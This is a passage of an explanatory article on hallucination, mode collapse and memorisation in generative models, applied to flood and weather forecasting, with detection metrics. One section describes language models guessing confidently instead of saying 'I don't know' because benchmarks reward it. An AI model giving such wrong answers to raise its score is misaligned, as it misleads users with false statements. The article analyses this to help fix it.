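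Some hallucinations look more like parts that don't belong together than a blend of two modes. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) examined the garbled writing in generated images. The models drew each symbol convincingly but almost independently of the others, so the symbols did not form valid text. Suppose a code of ones and zeros is valid only if it has an even number of ones. A model that gets the frequency of ones right at each position but chooses each digit independently will produce an invalid code half the time. The sea-level model that Howard and Barnes tested had a related weakness. It did well at each tide gauge but poorly on combinations of gauges.

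*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) treats mode interpolation as a partial explanation and looks instead at the directions in which an image can vary. A real hand can bend or turn, but its number of fingers can't change. In 128 generated images of hands, those that people had labelled as malformed tended to have more directions of variation, as if the number of fingers could vary too. The sample is small and the result is only an association. But Sobieski and colleagues also steered generation towards images with fewer such directions and got fewer malformed hands, which suggests that the extra directions contribute to the problem.

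### Facts that appear only once

Language models face a different difficulty, because many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn grammar from examples and apply it to new sentences, but it cannot work out one shelter's address from the addresses of others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that such facts set a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models.

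A language model is calibrated in this sense if its probabilities match the frequency of statements in real text. Among all statements it generates with probability z, the average probability in real text must also be z. This differs from the calibration of a model's stated confidence, such as being 80% sure of an answer.

Suppose the training text mentions local shelters' addresses 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions give an address that appears nowhere else in the text. If someone removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text didn't contain its address. This suggests that about 20% of future mentions will also give addresses that are absent from the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

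A calibrated model must give about the same share of its output, 20%, to addresses that were not in its training data. If it gave them less, it would produce familiar addresses more often than they appear in real text. But the model cannot distinguish correct unseen addresses from wrong ones. Each shelter has one correct address and perhaps thousands of plausible wrong ones, so almost all of the 20% goes to wrong addresses.

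The full result subtracts three corrections. With 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ m − c − 300(T/F) − 6.2/√n

Here m is the share of mentions that are the only mention of their fact, c measures how far the model is from calibration, T and F are the numbers of possible true and false statements of this kind, and n is the number of mentions. With 1,000 mentions, the last term is 0.196, which cancels almost all of the 20%. The best estimate is still near 20%, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a sample this small. With a million mentions and the same m, the last term falls to 0.006 and the guarantee is about 19%, if the model is calibrated and false addresses vastly outnumber true ones.

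The result also assumes that every mention in the training text is true and contains one fact, that mentions are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, and that all unseen addresses are equally likely to be correct. The 20% applies to all the statements about shelter addresses that the model generates without a prompt, not to its answers to users' questions, and the errors needn't be limited to shelters with a single mention. The argument fails for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a shelter accepts pets, because there are as many false statements as true ones.

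In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their argument starts from the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, using a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. A language model can take this test by accepting any statement to which it assigns a probability above a threshold. They proved that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the test, with corrections for calibration and for the ratio of valid to false statements. Before those corrections, a model that misjudges 10% of the test statements will make errors in at least about 20% of its own output.

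For facts without a pattern, the guaranteed minimum error rate again depends on the share of facts mentioned only once, but the correction for sample size is larger. If that share is 20%, the minimum is about 8% with a million training examples, and it takes around 100 million to raise it above 18%. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction between one-off details, which cause unavoidable errors at this stage of training, and recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not.

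### Does the result make hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem that hallucination is unavoidable applies only to calibrated models. The first stage of training naturally produces calibration, because a model that consistently gave some group of statements too much probability could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities down. Later training can weaken calibration, as it did for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program never hallucinates if it answers only from a fixed list and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

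In controlled experiments reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns deliberately made models less calibrated by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, and the models hallucinated less. However, such a model produces familiar facts too often and rare ones too seldom, a mild form of the narrowing in mode collapse.

The theorem also leaves many hallucinations unexplained. Published articles usually appear in several places, including indexes and their authors' web pages, so few should be mentioned only once, yet language models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one cause, since a model must store much more than article titles. Errors can also come from a model's design. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it gave 2 or 3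 in ten trials, though the answer is 1. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word first and counted correctly, a difference that a shortage of data about the word could not explain.

### Tests that reward guessing

If models can avoid false statements by abstaining, developers could train them to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

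Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 30. A second model answers the same 70 correctly, guesses on the rest and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores higher, 76 points to 70, even though it made 24 false statements and the first made none. If the scoring deducted one point for each error, the first model would score higher, 70 to 52.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right about a shelter's address would lose one point on average by giving it, so it should abstain. The threshold can reflect how much harm a wrong answer would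 do.

The count of benchmarks shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models it causes. Developers also use private tests and train on human ratings, which may reward caution or punish it. The proposal works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' answers and internal activity contain useful signals of that chance, but an estimate that is usually good may still be wrong for a rare local fact. Too much caution is also a problem, because a model that never gives a shelter's address can't help someone who needs it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, and says models can avoid hallucinating on those by abstaining.

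GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026 that has since had stronger successors, shows why accuracy alone can mislead. The website Live in the Future reports that it had the highest accuracy of any model up to then, 57%, on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, but a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate covers only the 43% of questions it didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them instead of abstaining. It therefore gave wrong answers to somewhat less than 39% of all the questions. The test is difficult by design, so the model probably gives wrong answers less often in ordinary use.

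### Detail that the input does not contain

Weather models often have to produce a fine map from a coarse one, which meteorologists call downscaling. Morteza Mardani and colleagues at Nvidia built a system called CorrDiff that turns weather maps of Taiwan with a grid spacing of 25 kilometres into maps with a spacing of 2 kilometres. Each coarse square covers about 156 fine ones, so many different fine maps would give the same average rainfall for the coarse square. Terrain and other weather variables narrow the possibilities, but they rarely determine where a particular thunderstorm will form.

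CorrDiff deals with this in two steps. One network predicts the average fine-resolution map for the given input, and a diffusion model then adds a possible version of the remaining detail. Running the second step again with different noise gives a different map, so several maps can be realistic even though at most one can match what happened.

Suppose a storm will drop 40 millimetres of rain on one quarter of a coarse grid square and none on the rest, and the input gives only the average of 10 millimetres. The storm is equally likely to hit any quarter. A blurred map that shows 10 millimetres everywhere has a mean squared error of 300. A perfect generative model puts the storm in one quarter at random. Its error is zero a quarter of the time and 800 otherwise, so it averages 600.

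The error doubles whenever the truth and the generated map are independent draws from the correct distribution for a given input. Their expected squared difference is then twice the variance, while the expected squared difference between the truth and the average map is just the variance. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2018) shows the same conflict in image restoration, where more realistic images can require larger errors. The blurred map also has a drawback, because it shows no town receiving enough rain to flood.

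An ensemble keeps the detail without presenting it as fact. Of 100 generated maps, about 25 would put the storm over each quarter of the square, so a forecaster could tell every town that it had a 25% chance of heavy rain. None of these maps is a hallucination, because each shows a possible outcome. But if the forecaster published a single map as the forecast, the storm's location would be an invention. It would be wrong three times in four, and each time the forecast would warn one quarter needlessly and fail to warn the quarter under the storm.

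Radar nowcasting predicts rain over the next few hours. In *Skilful precipitation nowcasting using deep generative models of radar* (2021), Suman Ravuri and colleagues trained a generative model on British radar images to predict rain up to 90 minutes ahead. More than 50 practising meteorologists compared its forecasts with those of two other methods and ranked it first for accuracy and usefulness in 89% of cases. They evidently found its sharper forecasts more useful than blurred ones. But the ranking doesn't measure how many rain cells were in the right place, and Ravuri and colleagues acknowledged that heavy rain at longer lead times remained difficult for every method they tested.

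A model's output is even less constrained where observations are missing. If a mountain blocks a radar beam, a model that fills the gap can use the surrounding rain near the edges, but further in it relies increasingly on what is typical in its training data. An unusual storm hidden behind the mountain would probably not appear in the result. Weather services have long filled such gaps with data assimilation, which combines observations with a physics-based model. Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* that this process also checks the quality of observations, corrects their biases, estimates uncertainty and produces a physically balanced starting state. A generative model that replaces data assimilation would need another way to do all of this.

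### New events and false events

A generated event that is missing from the record may be false, or it may be a possible event that the record is too short to include. Smoothing the score can produce either. If the river that produced the 2-metre and 6-metre crests can rise to any level between them, the generated 5-metre crest would be a useful new example. A model with the exact score for its training set could only have copied the two recorded floods. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) makes the same point about images, where users sometimes want combinations of features that no training image contains.

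Bhosale and colleagues build this distinction into their definitions. They call a sample hallucinated if the true density at that point is at or below a small threshold. Any other sample is memorised if it lies close to a training example and generalised if it does not. Novelty therefore separates generalised samples from memorised ones but doesn't show that a sample is hallucinated. Some researchers on language models instead define a hallucination as a statement without support in the training data. That definition can suit a model that should only report what its sources contain, but in flood forecasting it would count every unrecorded flood as a hallucination. In the invented valley, two records in three contain no flood on frozen ground, so a model trained on one of those records would count as hallucinating if it generated such a flood, even though this is the most dangerous real outcome.

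The threshold is also hard to choose for natural hazards. In tests with bell curves, researchers know the true density and can treat anything more than five or six standard deviations from every centre as false, but nobody knows the true density of extreme floods. A threshold high enough to exclude most impossible floods might also exclude a real one that occurs once in 10,000 years.

Methods that reduce hallucination can also make a model lose rare but valid outputs. Sobieski and colleagues show that their correction pushes samples towards peaks of the model's distribution. Bhosale and colleagues report that dynamic guidance, which steers each sample towards a recognised category, led to mode collapse in their tests. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text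 or miss part of the range of valid text. A developer who reports fewer false samples should therefore check whether rare but real ones have disappeared.

To show that a generated event is false, a forecaster needs evidence that it could not happen, such as a violation of physical law. A flood that covers the hilltops and leaves the valley floor dry is physically impossible, regardless of how long the record is. A flood half a metre higher than any on record may be possible, in which case the forecaster has to judge whether the model generates such floods about as often as they would occur.

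## Why do models copy their training data?

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would generate only copies of its training examples. Most large models produce new output because developers stop training long before that point. But a model trained on only a few hundred examples may start copying them before it has learned to generate anything good.

### Why a perfect fit produces only copies

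A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in an example, which amounts to guessing the original from its noisy version. The loss is the average squared error, and the guess that minimises it is a weighted average of all the training examples. An example gets more weight if it is more likely to have produced the noisy version. If x is the noisy value, t is the variance of the noise and xᵢ are the training examples, then

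best guess = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp[−(x − xᵢ)²/2t]

and the weights add up to 1. The score that the model follows is (best guess − x)/t.

Suppose a river's record contains three crests, of 2, 3 and 6 metres, and a partly denoised sample is at 4 metres. The best guess of its noise-free value depends on how much noise remains.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Weight on the 3-metre crest | Weight on each other crest | Best guess |
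|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 42% | 29% | 3.58 m |
| 1 m | 69% | 15% | 3.31 m |
| 0.5 m | 99.5% | 0.2% | 3.00 m |

In practice the sample moves as the noise shrinks, but it always ends at one of the three recorded crests, so the model will never generate a flood that crests at 4 metres. The random starting noise determines which crest the sample reaches, and over many runs each comes up a third of the time.

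*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this solution, which is the score of the training set after noise has blurred each example into a bell curve. As the noise shrinks, the curves narrow until only the examples remain. Language models have a similar perfect solution, because the distribution that makes the training text most probable is the distribution of the training text itself.

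*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) points out that this makes generation unlike ordinary prediction. A network that labels photographs can still label new ones well after fitting its training data perfectly, but a diffusion model with a perfect fit cannot produce anything new.

### Why most large models generate something new

Training takes a long time to reach the perfect solution, and longer with more examples. Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks with about 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared each with its two nearest training images. They counted a generated image as a copy if the nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

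Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, which is about 307,000 steps for a set of 1,024 images. For that set, the share of generated images that were copies rose from zero at 190,000 steps to 47.2% at 1.62 million.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same pattern in much larger networks, with about 500 million parameters. The networks were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 photographs from CIFAR-10 for 262,144 steps. By the end, copies made up 1% of the output for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. The training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of examples. This also held for a text diffusion model trained on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia.

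In another experiment, they trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no images in common, and gave both the same starting noise. Before the models started to copy, they generated nearly identical images, which indicates that they had learned features common to both sets. Once copying began, each model's output moved towards its own training set.

Favero and colleagues explain the delay by separating the score into two parts. The broad, smooth part is much the same for any sample of the data, and every example helps the model learn it. To copy an example, the model must also learn a steep slope around that one point. If there are n examples, each provides only 1/n of the training signal, so learning its slope takes about n times as long. They derived this mathematically for a simplified type of model. The smoothing that can produce false floods between two real kinds therefore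 also helps prevent copying.

Marion and Wu review three kinds of explanation for why a model might not copy its training data: the network is too small to store the data, the training procedure discourages copying, or the architecture favours general patterns. Their own experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that size is not a full explanation. Larger models started copying sooner, but they also produced better images before they did. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big models avoid copying because training ends before it starts. It remains unclear what a model learns before that point and why the result is so good. They kept the architecture fixed, so their experiments cannot show how much it contributes.

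Researchers also disagree about how to measure training time. Bonnaire and colleagues, like Favero and colleagues, found that the number of training steps determines when copying begins, not how often the model processes each example. In Marion and Wu's experiments, copying began proportionally earlier with larger batches, which suggests that the number of passes through the data matters. The groups used different batch sizes and, in some tests, different training algorithms. A developer therefore has to measure a safe stopping point rather than take one from a published study.

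### What this means for a few hundred events

In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiment, a model trained on about 330 images (100,000 divided by 300) would start copying them just as it reached good quality. With fewer images, it would start copying before quality levelled off.

Hazard archives are often about this small. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, which generates alternative versions of Texas rainstorms. Its developers found 389 storms in ten years of hourly rainfall and used 268 for training. At 300 steps per example, copying would begin after about 80,000 steps, so a developer could easily train the model for too long. That figure can't be applied directly to StormGen, which generates storms rather than faces and starts each one from the first hours of a real storm. Only a check of its output can show whether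 it copies.

Stopping training early may not help if the archive is too small to learn from. Favero and colleagues tested this with strings of symbols that followed an artificial grammar, so they could check whether a generated string was both new and valid. The model needed about 4,096 training strings to learn all the rules. With 16,384, it generated valid new strings before it began copying. With 256, it generated valid strings only by copying, so stopping earlier would have replaced copies with errors. In a more complex grammar, a model trained on 1,024 strings learned the rules for neighbouring symbols but not those for the whole string. A storm model with a similar weakness could generate storms in which the rain changed realistically from hour to hour but the whole sequence made no sense.

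In *Learning Climate Variability from Scarce Data with Diffusion Models*, Palma, Verjans and colleagues (2026) measured the shortage of data for El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. They used a simple statistical model to create 120,000 monthly maps of sea-surface temperature, then trained diffusion models on random subsets of them. Performance levelled off at about 7,000 maps. The observations available for training cover only 720 months, about a tenth of that, and a model trained on 720 of the simulated maps memorised heavily. Real observations may be even less informative, because they come from consecutive months, which closely resemble each other, whereas the 720 simulated maps were drawn from across 10,000 years.

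Global weather models have far more data, about 58,000 maps from 40 years at six-hour intervals. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran two such models, Aurora and SFNO, for a simulated year. The models' output stayed about as far from the nearest training map as from the second nearest, so there was no sign that they were copying past weather. However, both make point forecasts and are not diffusion models. The test also compared whole global maps, so it could miss a copied storm if the weather elsewhere differed.

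### What makes copying more likely

Duplicates give an example extra weight. If a second copy of the 6-metre crest were added to the record of three crests, the perfect solution would generate that crest half the time instead of a third. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of research on diffusion models, reports that researchers can extract an image more easily if it appears more often in the training data. Hazard archives can contain hidden duplicates, for example when two agencies log the same storm or a developer cuts one storm into overlapping sequences. Reweighting has the same effect, so the model should copy a flood sooner if it counts twice in training.

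Models are more likely to copy unusual examples because they have few similar ones to learn from. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), another survey, reports that examples with high memorisation scores tend to be atypical. The worst disaster in a hazard record is often the most unusual event, and therefore the one a model is most likely to copy.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also make a model copy its training data. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 8,192 pictures. Between training steps 8,192 and 262,144, the average similarity between its output and the nearest training picture doubled. Some of its final images were recognisable replicas, even though the model had first been trained on a far larger collection.

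Excess capacity speeds up both copying and useful learning. When Bonnaire and colleagues doubled the width of their network, it started producing good images and started copying in about half the time. The number of training images needed to avoid copying therefore stayed about the same for models with 1 million to 16 million parameters. Developers can prevent copying by making a model small enough, but it may then be too small to generate good output.

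### Copies extracted from large models

Large models usually generate new output, but researchers have extracted training data from many of them. In 2022, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues showed that image generators such as Stable Diffusion can replicate training pictures. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues later recovered 1,280 different training images from models trained on CIFAR-10, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). Carlini's team could search the training set for matches, which most outsiders could not do.

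More recent work has recovered much longer passages of text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports results for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. Two large versions of Meta's Llama appeared to have memorised most of several books and the whole of some. Smaller models generally memorised less, although some reproduced passages that probably appeared in many places in their training data.

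Commercial models can also reproduce their training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models available in 2025. They extracted nearly all of two copyrighted books from one model, but most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. The developers have since released stronger successors.

These studies measure what a determined researcher can extract, not how often a model copies in ordinary use. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that a passage is absent. Forecasting may lead a model to copy without anyone trying to make it do so, because a forecast often starts from the early stages of an event. If those stages closely match a storm in the training data, the model may reproduce the rest of that storm, much as the opening lines of a famous book can prompt a language model to recite what follows.

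### Does learning rare cases require memorising them?

Some memorisation may be necessary for accuracy. Feldman (2019) argues this for classifiers, models that assign labels, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. A classifier has memorised a label if it labels the example correctly after training on it but probably would not have otherwise.

Many data sets contain a few common kinds of case and a long tail of rare ones. In a set of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. If such a kind has a true share of about 1/n, it will probably come up again, so learning its label from the one example prevents future errors. If it is much rarer, learning its label gains almost nothing. One example isn't enough to tell these situations apart, so the most accurate strategy is to learn the label in every case, even though some of the examples will be flukes or mistakes. Feldman shows that

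expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

where τ is the expected true share of a kind that appears once in the training data. In Feldman's example, 50,000 examples come from 50,000 possible kinds, and the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs. A classifier that doesn't fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible one, whose error rate is about 15%.

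The proof assumes a distribution of rare cases, so *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the theory on real data. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* reports that removing examples with high memorisation scores from the training data increased errors on new cases, which supports the theory. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

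Feldman's argument applies fairly well to a model that only decides whether to issue a flood warning. If the record contains one flood caused by rain on frozen ground, the model should learn that such rain can cause a flood. The argument is much weaker for a model that generates whole floods. Feldman assumes that all cases of one kind have the same label, so the lesson from one example applies to the next. But two floods on frozen ground can differ in height, timing and extent, and a model that reproduces the recorded one will probably get the next one wrong. The model should learn from the recorded flood that such floods happen and roughly what they look like, but it has to use physics or similar floods elsewhere to learn how they vary.

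Forecasters also have information that Feldman's classifier lacks. A faulty gauge can produce a reading that looks like a unique flood, and a classifier trained only on the record may perform best by fitting it. A forecaster can compare the reading with nearby gauges and remove it if it is wrong.

### How copying harms a forecast

Copied events look realistic because they really happened, so an expert who inspects them one at a time may find nothing wrong. But there are too few different ones. If the 50 members of an ensemble replay the same three storms, their agreement will look like confidence. The model may also score well on past events from its training data but worse on new ones. For such reasons, *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) rules out copying before evaluating its artificial wind data in any other way.

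Copying can also make a short record seem longer than it is. Suppose 4 of 40 recorded floods overtopped a levee. The estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. A model that copies the record could generate 10,000 floods, about 10% of which would overtop the levee. A planner who treated these generated floods as independent observations would calculate a standard error of only 0.3 points, as if there were 250 times as much evidence, when the copies add none. A model that generalises doesn't add observations either, but it can at least generate floods that differ from those on record.

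The generated floods would also never exceed the largest recorded one. A 40-year record probably won't include a flood as large as the one with a 1% chance of occurring in any year. If it doesn't, a planner who set a levee's height from the copied floods would build it too low for that flood, even with 10,000 years of generated data.

Common summary statistics may not reveal memorisation. In Palma and colleagues' experiments, models trained on small samples sometimes reproduced the main spatial patterns of sea-surface temperature well even though they had memorised much of their training data.

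### Remedies and their costs

Early stopping is the most direct remedy. Favero and colleagues trained one model on 16,384 photographs and stopped just before it would have started copying them. The model produced no copies, and its image quality was the best of the training run. The researchers also used tests on sets of up to 2,048 photographs to predict when copying would begin with 16,384, and their estimate was off by only 12%.

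To know when to stop training, developers must set aside some events that the model doesn't train on, which shrinks an already small training set when there are only a few hundred. Image quality is an unreliable substitute. In Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10, it improved, worsened and then improved again, so a developer who stopped at the first decline could stop at the wrong time. A model that stops training early on too little data may also generate errors instead of copies, as the grammar experiment showed.

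Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but near-duplicates require judgement. Two similar entries may describe one flood that two agencies recorded, or two floods in different years. If there were two floods, deleting one entry makes that kind of flood seem rarer than it is.

Privacy-preserving training limits how much any one example can affect the model, usually by capping its influence and adding noise. In the standard guarantee, differential privacy, a parameter ε sets this limit. With ε = 1, including a given flood in the training data can make any output at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. This strongly discourages copying, but it also prevents the model from learning much from a flood that appears only once.

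Private training can reduce accuracy considerably. In one study Feldman cites, accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The losses can be larger for less common groups, which in a hazard archive would often be the events planners care about most.

Another approach is to learn general patterns from simulations and use the scarce observations only for a small correction. Palma and colleagues pre-trained a diffusion model on data based on 30 climate models and gave it eight numbers that identified the climate model behind each map. They then adjusted only those eight numbers, using 720 months of target data. The distance ratio in the table compares generated maps with new real maps by how close each set is to the training data. A value near 1 indicates no copying, and a value well below 1 indicates memorisation.

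| Training method | Correlation with true patterns | Share of true variance | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 months only, with simplified maps | above 0.85 | below 0.6 | below 0.6 |
| Climate models only | below 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Climate models, then ordinary fine-tuning | above 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Climate models, then adjusting eight numbers | above 0.85 | above 0.8 | about 0.95 |

Ordinary fine-tuning led to memorisation despite the pre-training. Adjusting eight numbers largely avoided it, probably because eight numbers can't store 720 maps. Training on climate models alone also avoided copying, but the generative model then reproduced the climate models' errors. The eight-number correction reduced those errors, although it might not remove an error that all the climate models share. The experiment covered single monthly maps, not forecasts that develop from a starting state.

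## How can each failure be detected?

Developers need different tests to detect missing outcomes, false outcomes and copies. Most of these tests compare a batch of generated examples with real ones. Forecasters can also compare their forecasts with what happened, but they learn less from this when events are rare or the model has memorised the answers.

### Why one score cannot separate the failures

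The Fréchet inception distance uses a neural network to turn each real and generated image into a list of numbers. It then treats the two sets of numbers as bell curves and compares their means and spreads. For a single number, such as the crest of a flood, the formula is

distance = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

The river whose floods crest at 2 or 6 metres with equal probability has a mean crest of 4 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres.

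| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the record | 4 | 2 | 0 | Nothing new |
| Bell curve | 4 | 2 | 0 | 38% of crests between 3 and 5 metres |
| Only 2-metre crests | 2 | 0 | 8 | Misses half of all floods |
| Wider bell curve | 4 | 4.83 | 8 | 20% of floods have a negative depth |

A model can therefore get a perfect score while copying or hallucinating, and a poor score can come from mode collapse or hallucination. The problem remains when there are many numbers per image. According to *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (2025), a model that produces clean samples of part of a distribution may score the same as one that produces diffuse samples of all of it. *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the Fréchet distance can fail to distinguish two very different distributions.

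*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) found a similar contrast in a diffusion model of brain scans. The model scored 0.073 on a measure of realism, fairly close to the 0 scored by a separate set of real scans, but its output covered only 38% of the real scans.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Three common measures separate realism from variety by drawing a neighbourhood around each example. The neighbourhood extends to the example's k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, where k is small, such as 3 or 5.

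- Precision is the share of generated examples that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one real example. A low value suggests hallucination.
- Recall is the share of real examples that fall in the neighbourhood of at least one generated example. A low value suggests mode collapse.
- Coverage is the share of real examples whose own neighbourhood contains at least one generated example. A low value also suggests mode collapse.

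With enough data, the precision of Model B from the invented valley should be about 90%, because 10% of its floods are impossible. Model A's coverage should be about 90%, because the two kinds of flood it never produces make up 10% of real floods.

Recall can miss mode collapse because generated examples that lie far apart have large neighbourhoods. If a model generates only two crests, of 2 metres and 6 metres, and k is 1, each neighbourhood has a radius of 4 metres. Every real crest up to 10 metres then counts towards recall, including 4-metre crests, which the model never generates. When Nishankar and colleagues removed more and more modes from a set of scans, recall rose at all 12 layers of the network they used to compare images, while coverage fell.

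Naeem, Oh and colleagues introduced coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), after showing that outliers could distort the existing measures and that these measures could fail to show when two distributions were identical. But coverage can also be too high, because one generated example may lie in the neighbourhoods of many real examples. If a test set contains ten similar floods on frozen ground and the model generates one, all ten may count as covered.

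*CADMA* (2026) addresses this by pairing each real example with at most one generated example, so only one of those ten floods would count. Its developers tested it on seven clusters of artificial data, gradually moving generated examples from six clusters into the seventh, which reduced the correct coverage from 1 to 1/7. Recall and ordinary coverage were off by about 0.2 on average, and the paired measure by 0.02. They also applied it to 25,000 images from StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the model produced too many red cars and failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters. The tests covered only images and artificial clusters, so they don't show how well the method would work on weather maps.

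High-dimensional data can also inflate coverage. *GICDM* (2026) explains that a few generated examples, called hubs, can lie close to many real ones and make them all look covered.

Precision is least reliable around unusual events. The largest flood on record has no close neighbours, so its neighbourhood is large, and an unrealistic generated flood within it may be counted as realistic. A generated flood outside every neighbourhood will fail the test even if it is physically possible and the record is too short to include one like it.

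Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested 12 measures of fidelity and diversity with simple checks on artificial data, and every measure failed many of the checks. They concluded that none could show whether a model is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another model. All 12 had difficulty detecting a large difference in one variable when many others were identical. They might therefore miss a storm with realistic wind and temperature but impossible rainfall. The results also depended on the amount of real data, in many cases even with around 10,000 examples, which is far more than most hazard archives contain.

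Räisä and colleagues found that all six diversity measures failed the main part of a check for "mode collapse", in which one wide cluster of generated examples covers two real clusters. This is less damaging than it sounds, because the model in that check doesn't leave out either real cluster. It adds false examples between them, which is hallucination, and all six fidelity measures responded correctly. Räisä and colleagues accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know where it fails.

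### Counting duplicates

Duplicates give a rough estimate of how many different outputs a model can produce. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same reasoning to test GANs. They generated a batch of images, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs and then looked for near-duplicates among them. If a model has N equally likely outputs, the chance of at least one duplicate in a batch of s samples is about

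1 − exp(−s²/2N)

If half of all batches of s samples contain a duplicate, this suggests that the model can produce roughly 0.7s² distinct outputs (the size of its support).

Two GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities produced duplicates in at least half of batches of about 400 images. This suggests that each GAN could produce only about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contained. The duplicates differed from the nearest training images, so the GANs were not simply copying. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, batches of 50 were enough to find duplicate cars, but finding duplicate ships took batches of 500.

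Model C, which reproduces 40 recorded floods, would produce a duplicate in 53% of batches of eight. Model A would pass the test because it can generate endless different winter floods, even though it never generates a thunderstorm flood. The test can also underestimate variety if a model produces one output much more often than others. An image that makes up 10% of the output will probably appear at least twice in 20 samples, however varied the other 90% is. The test is also difficult with blurry images, because people can't tell whether two of them show the same thing.

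### Checking the spread of an ensemble

A rank histogram shows whether the outcomes of many past forecasts fell evenly across the ensemble. For each forecast, the forecaster finds the outcome's rank by counting how many members were below it. In a calibrated ensemble of 50, all 51 possible ranks are equally likely, so the outcome should fall outside the ensemble 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. As *Xaurora* (2026) explains, a U-shaped histogram means the ensemble is too narrow, a hump means it is too wide, and a tilt indicates bias.

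Some AI ensembles do well on this test. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), the two outer bins held 4.6% to 5.2% of cases in ten-day forecasts, against an ideal of 4%. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) found U-shaped histograms in rain forecasts several weeks ahead, both for its own diffusion model and for the European Centre's forecasts. Because a U shape is not specific to generative models, it doesn't by itself prove mode collapse.

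Forecasters also compare the ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) gives the formula, in which M is the number of members:

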